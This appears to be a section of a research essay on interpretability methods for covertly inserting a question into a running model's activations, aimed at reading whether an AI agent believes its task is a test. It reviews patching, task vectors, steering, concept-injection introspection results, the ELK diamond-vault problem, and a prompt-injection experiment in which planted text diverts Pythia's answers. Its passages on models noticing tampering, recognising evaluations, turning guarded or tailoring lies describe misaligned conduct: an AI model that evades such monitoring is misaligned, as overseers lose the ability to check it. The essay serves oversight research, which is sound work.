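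Some heads were highly specialised. When the question asked for the city and the city was Cusco, one head in layer 22 attended to the city and contributed to the answer. It contributed little for any other city. A head in layer 20 did the same for Valencia.

Evidence from larger tasks is similar. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compares the attention heads that models use to fetch information from long texts. The heads used for a realistic task mostly resembled those used for an artificial version of it, with a similarity above 0.66 (1 means identical), except when the artificial version was purely symbolic. The heads used for question answering were much less similar to those used for finding the right document to cite in a summary, which suggests that different tasks use different subsets of heads.

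So the reusable part may be the place where the model holds the question, while different components answer it each time. This would make hijacking easier in one way, since investigators could insert a question into the stream at the right layer without knowing which heads would answer it. But it would give them less reason to trust the answers to new questions. Even if a method works on a hundred test questions, the next one may depend on components that none of the tests used. Reliability could also depend on the correct answer. A model might have heads that readily retrieve "in the vault" but none that retrieve "replaced by a fake", so its answers would be less reliable if the diamond had been replaced.

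Patching might also push the model into an artificial state, where it answers the transplanted question through a different process from the one it normally uses. Variengien and Winsor tested this by moving a question about the character's name into prompts that had asked about the season. They compared the results with those from ordinary prompts that asked for the name, about the same stories. After patching, the model gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69 and gave the season almost none, even though the question about the season was still in the text. On average, the components' direct contributions were within 12% of those in the ordinary prompts. Attention heads contributed about 11% less, and feed-forward layers about 5% more.

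The averages hide some differences, because only 57% of the important components were the same as in the ordinary prompts. Still, the patched model mostly seems to use its normal mechanisms. Redirecting attention alone was much less effective. When the researchers made every head attend to the story as it would if the prompt had asked for the name, the name's probability reached only 0.14, and the feed-forward layers contributed about a quarter less than usual. The researchers speculate that the original question still influenced these layers, causing them to suppress an answer that didn't fit it. Replacing the whole activation would prevent this by removing the original question from the last token.

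This closer study covers one small model and one task, and Variengien and Winsor describe its conclusions as preliminary.

### Finding the question inside attention heads

Looking for the question in the queries of particular attention heads is more precise than replacing a whole activation, which moves everything in it. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with the heads that pick out fruit or vehicles from a list. They call these filter heads, because the query specifies a condition and the head selects the items that meet it.

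They began by patching one head's query at a time, but this was often too weak to change the model's answer, partly because other heads worked against the change. They therefore searched for a group of heads to patch together. For each head, they set

query = mask × query from the first prompt + (1 − mask) × query from the second prompt

where the mask is 1 if they patch the head and 0 if they leave it alone. An automatic search over 1,024 examples chose masks that made the model select the item matching the first prompt's question, with a penalty for every extra head. This produced the group of 79. Only 7 of them are among the 79 heads most involved in representing which task a set of worked examples demonstrates, so the filter heads appear to be a separate group.

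To see what the query is compared with, the researchers patched in a new question and then swapped the keys of two list items. The heads should then have selected the item with the matching key, even if it was the wrong kind of object. The model chose that item in 78% of cases. So the query holds the condition, the keys describe the items, and each can be changed separately.

Patching whole activations in the same Llama-70B model gave a sequence much like the one from 2023. Between about layers 30 and 55 of 80, the patch transferred the question, with around 70% success, and after layer 60 it transferred the finished answer. Patching only the filter heads' queries transferred less unwanted information, but still some. When this patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the first prompt's answer. The researchers reduced this error by averaging the queries from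 several reorderings of the first list, which raised success by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Further transfer tests showed how far the same heads could be used:

- Longer lists made little difference. Success stayed close to 80% with seven wrong items in the list.
- The heads worked in several selection tasks, including choosing the first or last item of a given type. But a query saved from a "first" or "last" task transferred poorly to other tasks, perhaps because it mixed the condition with the instruction about which match to choose.
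- Counting needed something more. Heads that the researchers found using selection tasks failed to transfer a question into a counting task, and disabling the heads found for counting reduced accuracy only to about 90%.
- Gemma-27B has filter heads too. Their queries worked 76% to 85% of the time across every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Smaller Llama and Gemma models also have them, though they transfer somewhat less well between tasks.

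Some of the failures seem to come from the material the question was about. Putting "Recall the nationality of these people" before the list raised success in selecting people by nationality from about 50% to 62%, and a similar instruction raised success with landmarks from 58% to 67%. Without the instruction, the model presumably had not always retrieved each person's nationality as it read the names, so the transplanted query had nothing to match. An investigator might therefore put the right question in the right place and still get a wrong answer, because nothing had prompted the model to retrieve the relevant facts.

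The search failed altogether for yes-or-no questions about whether a list contains a certain kind of item. The heads it selected could not reliably transfer the question even to other examples of the same task. The model evidently answers these questions in some other way, so a failed search is not evidence that the model isn't answering the question.

The researchers removed the marks that the model puts on matching items by replacing each item's activations with ones from neutral text. This cut accuracy to 46% when the question came before the list, but left it at 96% when the question came after. Even with the question first, the filter heads still held some trace of the question, and queries saved from these prompts worked about 40% of the time in prompts with the question last. This helps explain why Variengien and Winsor could move questions between the two formats, since the activation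 can still contain a usable question even when the model mostly relies on the marks.

The most suggestive examples for an auditor involve falsehoods. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave the model short paragraphs that mixed true and false sentences, then asked it to identify the false information. One false sentence was that the astronomer Carl Sagan won a Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*. The filter heads attended to the ends of the false sentences, although the researchers had found these heads using lists of objects. The researchers present these cases only as illustrations and give no success rate. The prompts also asked openly for the false statements, so the examples aren't evidence about a model that has a reason to hide its answer.

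### A question that never reaches the last token

Most of these experiments look for the question at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a case where that would be the wrong place to look. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images as well as text. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

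The researchers again copied activations between two runs, this time with different images and different questions. They arranged the panels so that each kind of information the copied activations might carry would lead the model to answer with a different letter. If the first run asked about a heart, for example, carrying over the question would make the model give the letter inside the heart in the second image. Carrying over the heart's location would make it give the letter at that location in the second image, even if the shape there was not a heart.

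At the last token, patches up to layer 20 changed almost nothing, patches at layers 23 to 29 carried the location, and patches from layer 30 on carried the first run's answer. Patches carried the question in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer. The sequence looks like the one in Pythia, with an intermediate stage between no effect and a copied answer, but by that stage the model has already used the question to find the right panel. If the matching shape had been in the same place in both images, the researchers could not have told a patch that carried the question from one that carried the location.

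The model held the question at an earlier token, the word naming the shape. Patching the queries of eight heads there moved the question in 81% of cases. When the researchers instead patched the keys that a group of eight heads read from the image, the model searched the first image's layout for the shape in the second question, with 83% success. Patching both queries and keys moved the resulting location in 95% of cases. The heads that found the location worked for questions about colour as well as shape.

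A separate group of 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, then carried the location to the last token. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the earlier text, the model kept its original answer in only 8% of cases, compared with almost 100% when they did the same to random heads. Other heads used the location to read the letter from the image. All three kinds of heads appeared in Qwen models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

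In both this task and the list-selection task, the question comes after the material. Even so, Qwen had already applied the question before the last token, while Llama-70B was still applying it at the last token. Investigators therefore can't rely on a standard location and have to search across tokens as well as layers, using pairs of prompts that distinguish a question from a partial result. This is possible when people have written both questions and know both answers. It is much harder for a question that a model generates itself, because nobody knows in advance what it is or when it arises.

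### Questions the model forms for itself

The same study includes a task that comes closer to this. When asked for the letter inside each heart, the model has to work out, after every letter it writes, which heart comes next. That question isn't in the prompt.

Gandikota and colleagues looked for how the model keeps track of its place. In one run, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The researchers copied the activation at the comma after the second letter into the last token of a new run, where the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the model had written nothing yet. If the activation encoded "two letters written", the model should skip two hearts and read panel 3. If it encoded "panels 2 and 4 are done", the model should read panel 1. If it encoded "done as far as panel 4", the model should read panel 6.

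At layer 20, the model read panel 6 in 98% of cases. Patches from layers 13 to 18 usually made it read panel 3 instead, so the same comma held a count a few layers earlier. In a related experiment, patches from layer 22 on carried the location of the first run's next answer. The part of the internal question that specifies where to continue from could therefore be isolated at only about two layers. But investigators could move it to another image and combine it with a request for a different shape. This is some of the best evidence that they can locate part of a question the prompt never states.

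Replacing the rest of that question was harder. When Gandikota and colleagues changed which panels counted as matches at the word naming the shape, the next answer in the list changed in only 21% of cases. The model had searched the image again at the comma and found the original matches. Inserting a new question once, even in the right place, can therefore fail to change the answer if the model returns to the original question at a later token.

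## Putting a question into a running model

Even if investigators find where a model holds a question, the model might not answer one they insert there. In most of the transplants described so far, the second prompt also asked a question, so the model was already preparing to answer something. For the third premise to hold, the model must answer an inserted question even when nothing else in the run calls for an answer. Whether it does depends partly on how investigators insert the question.

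### Transplanting a question

Variengien and Winsor copied the last-token activation of a donor prompt into the prompt they wanted to question. To do the same, investigators need to know the right layer and have a donor prompt that asks their question. They don't need to know the answer, and because they copy the whole activation, they don't need to know which part of it stands for the question.

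A transplant has no strength setting, so researchers control its effect by choosing how much of the activation to replace. Replacing one attention head's query is often too little to change the answer, while transplanting a whole activation from a later layer also brings over the donor's answer. These tasks don't show what happens when a question doesn't fit the text, because every question had an answer in every text. A model asked for the city in a story that doesn't mention one might name a city anyway.

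### Building a question from examples

In 2023, two groups showed that a model can answer a question that its prompt doesn't ask. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". The examples imply a question (what colour is it?) without stating it. To extract the question, the researchers swapped the last item for an unrelated one, a plum, and saved the activation at the final arrow. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and put the saved activation, which they call a task vector, into the same layer at that arrow:

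θ = activation at the arrow, at layer L, after reading S and x′

answer = f(x; θ)

S is the set of examples, x′ is the plum, x is the corn, and f is the model running without the examples. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, using the vector instead of the examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%.

An inserted question can also override one in the prompt. When the prompt's examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. When the examples were of the past tense but the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

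Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and put one head's average back at a time to see how far the right answer's probability recovered. The heads with the largest effect across tasks formed a set A, with 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their averages, and the researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token:

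v_t = sum over the heads in A of each head's average output on task t

new activation = old activation + v_t

Given a single word and no examples, GPT-J did the intended task an average of 5.5% of the time across six tasks, such as giving antonyms and capitals. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the model raised this to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures exclude items that the models got wrong even with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

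The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time. This is good evidence for the third premise, since the opposite of x isn't the natural way to complete the sentence.

The effect here also depends on what is added, at which layer, and how often. Averaging whole activations and adding the result at the same layer gave GPT-J only 9.5% accuracy. Even the function vector did almost nothing in late layers, which suggests that it triggers later computation and doesn't itself contain the answer. In the tests on sentences, the researchers added the vector at each new word, and the French vector sometimes made the model go on to translate the whole sentence.

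Investigators can check such a vector against questions they can answer themselves before trusting it. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed only if inserting it brings the model's performance close to its level with examples and above its level without them.

The more serious drawback is that investigators must supply examples with correct answers. For "is this a test?", they would have to collect situations and label them, and the model could learn from those labels to say what the labeller would say, which is the human simulator problem again. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the preceding examples. If so, the vector may be closer to a blended example than to a question, which makes the problem more worrying. A transplant avoids it because investigators can write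 the question out in the donor prompt.

### Steering

Investigators can also add a direction that they get by contrasting two kinds of text. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, use a standard recipe:

v_c = a_c − a_baseline

h′ = h + α · v_c

Here a_c is the activation when the model processes text about concept c, a_baseline is the activation for neutral text, h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and α sets the strength. Investigators have to choose contrasting prompts, a layer and a strength, but they don't need labelled answers.

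However, such a direction usually represents a topic rather than a question. A vector for "cat" makes a model start talking about cats, not work out whether a cat is present. A vector for "test" might likewise lead an agent to treat its situation as a test, which would change the belief the investigators wanted to read. They could instead contrast prompts that ask whether something is a test with prompts that ask something else. This should give a direction closer to the question, though probably still mixed with the topic.

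The strength, α, is hard to set because too small a value has no effect, too large a value makes the output incoherent, and the workable range differs between models. Lederman and Mahowald used strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen3-235B and 7 to 10 for Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. In both, responses became less coherent as strength increased. They kept settings where as few as 5% of responses at some layers were coherent, and calculated their results from only the coherent ones. That is reasonable for studying a mechanism, but an auditor with one agent to question can't discard most of its answers.

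A direction can also mean different things at different layers, so a vector that works at one layer may not work at another. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa trained models to report when someone was steering them. In an ordinary run, the injected vector gradually rotated as it passed through the layers, and vectors for different concepts ended up pointing the same way. When the researchers inserted the original vector directly at the final layer, the probability of a report was 0.33, about the same as for random noise. The rotated version did trigger a report.

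### One trusted question for many texts

Variengien and Winsor also tried inserting a question to counter prompt injection, in which text in a document diverts a language model from the user's request. They took stories, each followed by a question about which city it was set in, and planted text between the story and the question to make the model name a different city. For Pythia-410m, a small model, they planted an instruction to answer the question, followed by a statement that the next story was set in, for example, Paris. For the larger Pythia-12b, they used a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, stating that the story took place in Paris.

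They then wrote one clean prompt, with a different story but the same question, and checked that the model answered it correctly. They saved the prompt's last-token activation at the layer where transplants worked best and copied it into every untrusted prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Planted text | Pythia-410m | Pythia-410m with trusted question | Pythia-12b | Pythia-12b with trusted question |
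|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Harmless instruction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| "Next story" sentence | 0 | 70.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Russian sentence | 84 | 100 | 15.5 | 97.5 |

One activation, from a prompt that a person had checked once, restored most of the accuracy lost to the planted text. When there was no planted text, the method lowered Pythia-12b's accuracy only slightly, from 100% to 98%. It also doesn't need correct answers for the untrusted texts, which an auditor wouldn't have.

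The task was about as favourable as it could be, though. Each answer was a single word that appeared in the story. The untrusted prompts already contained the question about the city, so the patch restored a question that the planted text had displaced. An auditor would want to add a question that wasn't in the prompt, and the model might have to infer the answer from many details. The answer also came out as the model's next word, after passing through all the remaining layers, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could read it before the model has computed its output. And the patch corrects only the question, so if planted text had changed how the model read the story, the model would have answered the trusted question incorrectly.

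Variengien and Winsor used the same patches to look for tampering. They flagged a text if patching in the trusted question changed the model's answer, or if moving the text's last-token activation into the trusted prompt changed the trusted answer. This caught 94% of the texts with the Russian sentence in Pythia-12b and 80% of those with the "next story" sentence in Pythia-410m. It also flagged 6% and 16%, respectively, of the texts with nothing planted in them.

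In the next test, the planted text named the correct city, so the model would presumably give the right answer for the wrong reason. Detection fell to 36% in Pythia-12b and 6% in Pythia-410m, and a harmless instruction was flagged 21% of the time in Pythia-12b. An auditor has a similar problem when a reply sounds honest but it is unclear what produced it.

### Whether the model registers the intrusion

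A covert question is useful only if inserting it doesn't change the answer. If a model detects that something has altered its activations, it might become guarded or revise its view of its situation. Concept injection experiments, in which researchers steer a model and then ask whether it noticed, give some idea of how likely this is.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for a word, he recorded the activations just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activations for other words. On injection trials, he added the vector while the model read the question and wrote its reply. A trial counted as a success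 only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The order was required because a model that had already named the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the vectors were injected at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make models answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

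These figures suggest that a model usually wouldn't mention a covert question. Even a model that knew about the injections and was told to look for them missed most of them. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, so later models may notice more, although capability didn't predict performance among the others.

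Another of his experiments suggests a different risk. He forced the model to reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident, but if he had injected "bread" into its activations before the forced reply, it often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. A model could similarly take an inserted question for its own thought. This might help to get an ordinary answer, but it might also make an agent start wondering whether it is in a test when it never had before.

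#### Silence is weak evidence

A model may detect steering without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues at ACS Research in Prague adapted Lindsey's experiment to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. A transformer stores keys and values for each token it processes so that later tokens can attend to them. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the fixed text of the first part of a conversation, and turned the steering off before asking the model about it. Any sign of detection therefore had to come from the stored keys and values.

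When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, which raised the figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. When they converted the activations in the later layers into words, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and injections had almost no effect on factual questions with clear answers. But on questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections shifted the answer by up to 25.8 percentage points.

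The effect of the wording varied between models. The explanatory document greatly helped Qwen-32B but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, so an auditor can't rely on one fixed question to find out whether a model has noticed.

The training that turns a model into an assistant may suppress these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed Gemma 3 27B's directions associated with refusing requests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. So a model's habit of denying that it has inner states could hide the effect of an injection.

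The injected concept remained available through the stored keys and values after the steering had stopped, so anyone who inserts a question once may be wrong to assume that its effects end there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also note that researchers commonly propose steering as a way to stop models from recognising tests, and warn against assuming that models won't notice it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Rivera and Africa's work, that a steered model may comply because it noticed the steering.

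#### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue in their March 2026 paper that models detect that something has happened but mostly guess at what. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 4–54% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama 3.1 405B claimed to detect one in 4–32% and named the right concept in at most 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but the 30 and 50 trials run without injections were too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

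The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Correct guesses came later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the steering needed time to bring up the concept. When the researchers stopped steering once the prompt ended, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in the later layers.

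Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found that Qwen-32B's activations indicated which of nine listed concepts had been injected almost every time for "programming" and never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows that the effects of steering persist, but not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. This distinction matters less for a covert question than for a theory of introspection, because a lingering effect can distort an answer whether or not the model recognises it.

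If detection doesn't depend on content, a model that detects an intrusion may be unable to identify which question the investigators asked. That would make it harder for the model to tailor a lie to the question, though it could still become more cautious in general.

A more immediate problem is that steering can push a model towards "yes" on questions that resemble the one under study, even when it doesn't change its answers to simple factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald found this with their controls. Under steering at one of the layers they trusted most, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it reported an injection into another model about as often as one into itself. A "yes" to "is this a test?" would be hard to interpret without similar controls.

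These studies added artificial directions for single concepts, usually across many tokens, and then asked the model openly about the injection. None of them inserted a question. A transplant changes only one token and uses an activation that the model produced itself, so it may be less noticeable. But that activation doesn't fit the run it is put into, and an anomaly detector would pick up that kind of mismatch.

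### Asking an agent whether this is a test

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a company's payroll software and has just opened a file in which every employee is named John Smith. Investigators want to know whether the agent thinks the job is a test.

The investigators start with transcripts of other jobs, half of them openly tests and half openly live, and end each with "Is this a test or live? One word:". Offering two words is safer than asking for yes or no, because of the bias towards "yes" and because yes-or-no transplants failed in the list experiments. Half the transcripts should offer the words in the opposite order. The investigators save the last-token activations and average them, so that the donor transcripts' own answers largely cancel out. Next, they insert the average into further transcripts that state plainly whether the job is a test, and look for a layer where the model gives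 the right answer for each transcript. If they find none, they should stop.

They then pause the agent and work on a copy of its run, which they delete afterwards. The original never contains the inserted question, so nothing can linger in its stored keys and values. In the copy, they insert the question at the last token and compare the probabilities of the two words:

s(q, m) = log P("test") − log P("live")

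where q is the inserted question and m is the run. They repeat this on a second version of the run, m₀, which has realistic employee names but is otherwise identical. They also need a control question, q₀, that uses the same two words but isn't about this job, such as whether some other agent's job, described in the donor prompt, is a test or live. The quantity of interest is

D = [s(q, m) − s(q, m₀)] − [s(q₀, m) − s(q₀, m₀)]

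The first bracket measures how much the suspicious names change the answer to the inserted question. The second, which is subtracted, measures how much the names push the model towards the word "test" regardless of the question. If D is clearly above zero, the answer depends on both the question and the evidence in the run.

Several other copies would show whether the insertion itself is working:

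- An untouched copy gives the agent's next action and its usual probabilities for the two words.
- A copy that receives its own activation back should behave identically. If it doesn't, there is a fault in the software.
- Copies that receive random noise of the same size show how much any disturbance favours "test".
- Copies that receive questions with known answers, such as which programming language the file uses, show whether the agent answers inserted questions at this point in its run.
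- Copies that receive activations only from test donors, or only from live donors, show whether the transplant is carrying an answer. If it is, the reply will follow the donors.
- Copies in which the investigators type the question openly show whether asking covertly makes any difference.

The investigators would also need to insert an unrelated question a few tokens earlier in some copies, and see whether this makes the agent more likely to answer "test". People rarely tamper with the activations of an agent doing ordinary work, so an agent that detects tampering has good reason to conclude that it is being tested. If the tampering pushes both versions of the run towards "test" by the same amount, the push cancels out of D, and the investigators can still conclude that the agent finds one version more test-like than the other. But if the agent answers "test" in a single run, it may have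 correctly inferred this from the insertion itself.

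## Whether our questions can be put in the model's terms

The fourth premise is that investigators can express their question in the format the model's own process accepts. The investigators who questioned the payroll agent wrote their donor transcripts in English and assumed that "Is this a test or live?" would mean the same thing to the agent as it did to them. Experiments so far support the premise only for familiar things like cities and fruit. It is less clear whether it would hold for a question about the diamond if the model kept track of the vault in its own way.

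### When the model has no matching concept

A predictor that records what occupies each point in space has no entry for "diamond", but it holds enough information to work out where the diamond is. Another predictor might have learned only that the two cameras and the scale under the pedestal agree, except after certain commands to the vault's motors. It could then forecast the footage without representing any object that stays in place. One of those commands may swap the diamond for a fake, and an engineer who noticed that command in the activations could conclude that the diamond was gone. But the predictor doesn't need that conclusion to forecast the footage, so it may have no process that could answer whether the diamond is still there.

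Christiano and colleagues doubt that an AI will think purely in terms of physics. They also imagine one that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants. They worry most about messier mismatches, where the model's internal states are neither smaller parts of human concepts nor larger groupings of them. Their example is the language models of 2021, in which people could recognise some of the computations but could not recognise many others, though they think it plausible that these models mostly used human concepts that nobody had yet found in them.

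Optimists expect that our questions can be put in the model's terms because language models learn by predicting what people write. People write about diamonds, vaults and theft, and a model without those concepts would predict such text badly. An AI that can predict what people say using "diamond" and "still in the room" should also be able to understand a question that uses those words.

Later experiments support the optimists on everyday concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku could use California in place of Texas, so it had something close enough to the concept of a state. The queries that Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted worked across languages, which suggests that they encoded a type of object rather than a particular word. The heads that Gandikota and colleagues found in 2026 handled both shape and colour.

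However, all these researchers chose human concepts in advance and then looked for them. They could have succeeded even if much of the model's computation used other concepts. A model might also have a human concept without planning in terms of it. For example, with enough further training on running a vault, an AI might still use the concept "diamond" when talking to its owner while its plans came to depend on something else.

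### Two processes that could answer

A model that talks to people needs to predict what they would say, and a model that acts needs to keep track of whatever its plans depend on. If it does these things separately, it contains two processes that could answer a question about the diamond. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a way to write down what an ideal human reasoner would say:

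human answer = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, s is a possible state of the world as people conceive of it, O(s) is what they would observe in that state, and ω is what they did observe. The person works out how probable each state is, and Answer turns those probabilities into a reply. We can write the answer that investigators want in a similar way:

planner's answer = Answer(q, translate(z))

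where z is the model's own record of the situation and "translate" converts it into the states that people think in. The first formula needs no translation, because everything in it is already in human terms. This is the basis of an argument that hijacking could reach the wrong process.

1. The model has a process that predicts what people would say about a situation. This is the safest premise, since training on human text directly rewards such a process.

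2. Its plans depend on a separate record of the situation. This is less certain, because a single store of facts might serve both purposes, with the model adjusting what it says to suit the speaker.

3. The two processes take questions in different forms. The one that predicts people has learned from words, while the planner may only ever compare the expected results of different actions.

4. Investigators build their question from human text, whether they transplant an activation or contrast two sets of prompts.

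5. An inserted question goes to the process whose format it fits best. The transplants described so far couldn't test this, because a person who had read the same story or list would have given the same answer as the model.

If all five hold, the investigators get a prediction of what people would say. Checking the method on questions with known answers may not reveal the problem, because people usually answer those questions correctly.

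Christiano and colleagues considered a related case in which a trained reporter reuses the predictor's existing model of people. They set it aside because a reporter could learn to imitate people even without reusing that model. This reuse is the main case for hijacking, because nobody trains a reporter and the inserted question can reach only what the model already contains. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* suggests changing the learning process so that honest answering offsets its extra complexity by narrowing down the possible models of people. That might help developers, but not investigators who have to work with a finished model.

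#### A case where the answers differ

Researchers can tell the two processes apart by varying the facts and the appearances separately. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is on its pedestal and one where it isn't. Only the direct translator's answer changes between them.

Suppose an agent runs the vault and reads the motor logs, while the owner sees only the camera footage. Investigators write four versions of the run and insert the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" into each. In the second version, the camera is replaying an old recording of an empty pedestal. In the third, a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake.

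| Diamond | Footage | Answer from the planner's record | Prediction of the owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| In the vault | Empty pedestal | Yes | No |
| Stolen | Diamond | No | Yes |
| Stolen | Empty pedestal | No | No |

If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of "yes" in the four versions, then

effect of the diamond = ½[(p₁ − p₃) + (p₂ − p₄)]

effect of the footage = ½[(p₁ − p₂) + (p₃ − p₄)]

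The planner's record would give an effect of 1 for the diamond and 0 for the footage, and a prediction of the owner's answer would give the reverse. Suppose the investigators measure probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four versions. The diamond then has an effect of 0.3 and the footage an effect of 0.5, so the answer depends more on the footage than on the diamond. If they had tested only the first and last versions, where the footage is accurate, they would have concluded that the method worked.

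This test can't distinguish the planner's record from a process that predicts what the investigators would say, because the investigators know the truth in all four versions and both would give the same pattern. The investigators could look for further evidence in the agent's behavior. If the agent sends guards after a thief whenever the diamond is missing, they could look for a change to its activations that makes it call the guards off, and check whether the answer to the inserted question changes too.

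Timing might also help. Christiano and colleagues note that a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator normally has to wait for the predicted footage. But they also give a counterexample in which the thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens. The predictor can then determine that people will be fooled before it determines whether the theft goes ahead, so the human simulator can answer first.

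### Interpretations that make any answer come out right

A more general objection comes from logic. An interpretation, in the logician's sense, assigns each word in a language to something in a collection of objects. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. If investigators may interpret a model's internal states however they like, they can probably find a translation that gives the expected answers, even if it matches "diamond" to the states the model uses for eggs. Speakers of two human languages can object to a bad translation between them, but here only the people asking the questions give feedback.

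The same thing happens with probes. If an activation is a list of d numbers, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on d + 1 examples, unless the examples line up in some special way. With 4,096 numbers, it could fit random labels on 4,097 examples. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples to detect a dictionary that has only memorised the old ones. A dictionary that tracks what people would say also works on new examples, so this test doesn't detect it.

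Hijacking leaves less room for this when the answer comes out as one of the model's own words, but investigators still have to choose where to insert the question. Suppose they try every combination of 80 layers and 50 token positions, 4,000 places in all, and test each with ten yes-or-no questions. If the answers were random, each place would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so about four would pass by luck. With 30 questions, the expected number falls to about 0.000004. Asking more questions makes lucky passes very unlikely, but it doesn't solve the problem of two answerers.

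Another safeguard would be to watch the model's concepts form during training. If a particular internal state began to track diamonds when diamonds first appeared in the training data, that would be evidence, in addition to the matching answers, that the state refers to diamonds. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a further reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so well that no feasible analysis of the finished code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If the same is possible for a network's weights, examining the finished network might not be enough.

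#### Whether simplicity picks out the right interpretation

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules, to test their hope that a preference for simple reporters would favour the direct translator. In their example, the predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell one that moves diagonally. Asked how likely it is that an object is at a certain place and time, the two reporters would calculate

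direct translator: sum over h of P(h) × [1 if h contains the object's cell pattern there, otherwise 0]

human simulator: sum over h of P(h) × P(a person would infer the object there | the counts in h)

where h is a possible history of the grid and P(h) is the predictor's probability for it. The direct translator has to store each object's cell pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how people expect objects to behave, which grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator may therefore be the simpler of the two.

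Favoring fast reporters seemed more promising to them, because the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to separately compute what a person would infer. But this helps only if the training questions are hard enough for the difference in speed to matter, which they couldn't guarantee.

They apply the same reasoning to interpretability. If a single neuron recorded whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could find it fairly easily. They might instead find a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond", but they could perhaps rule that out by checking how it relates to other neurons. The authors worry about cases where a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, because such a complicated interpretation could itself supply the structure that researchers hoped to find in the model.

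Transplanting a question is simple by this standard, because there is little to choose besides the donor prompt, the layer and the token. This makes it unlikely that "diamond" will mean eggs. It doesn't make the planner's record easier to reach, since the simplest route from an English question may lead to the model's prediction of what people would say.

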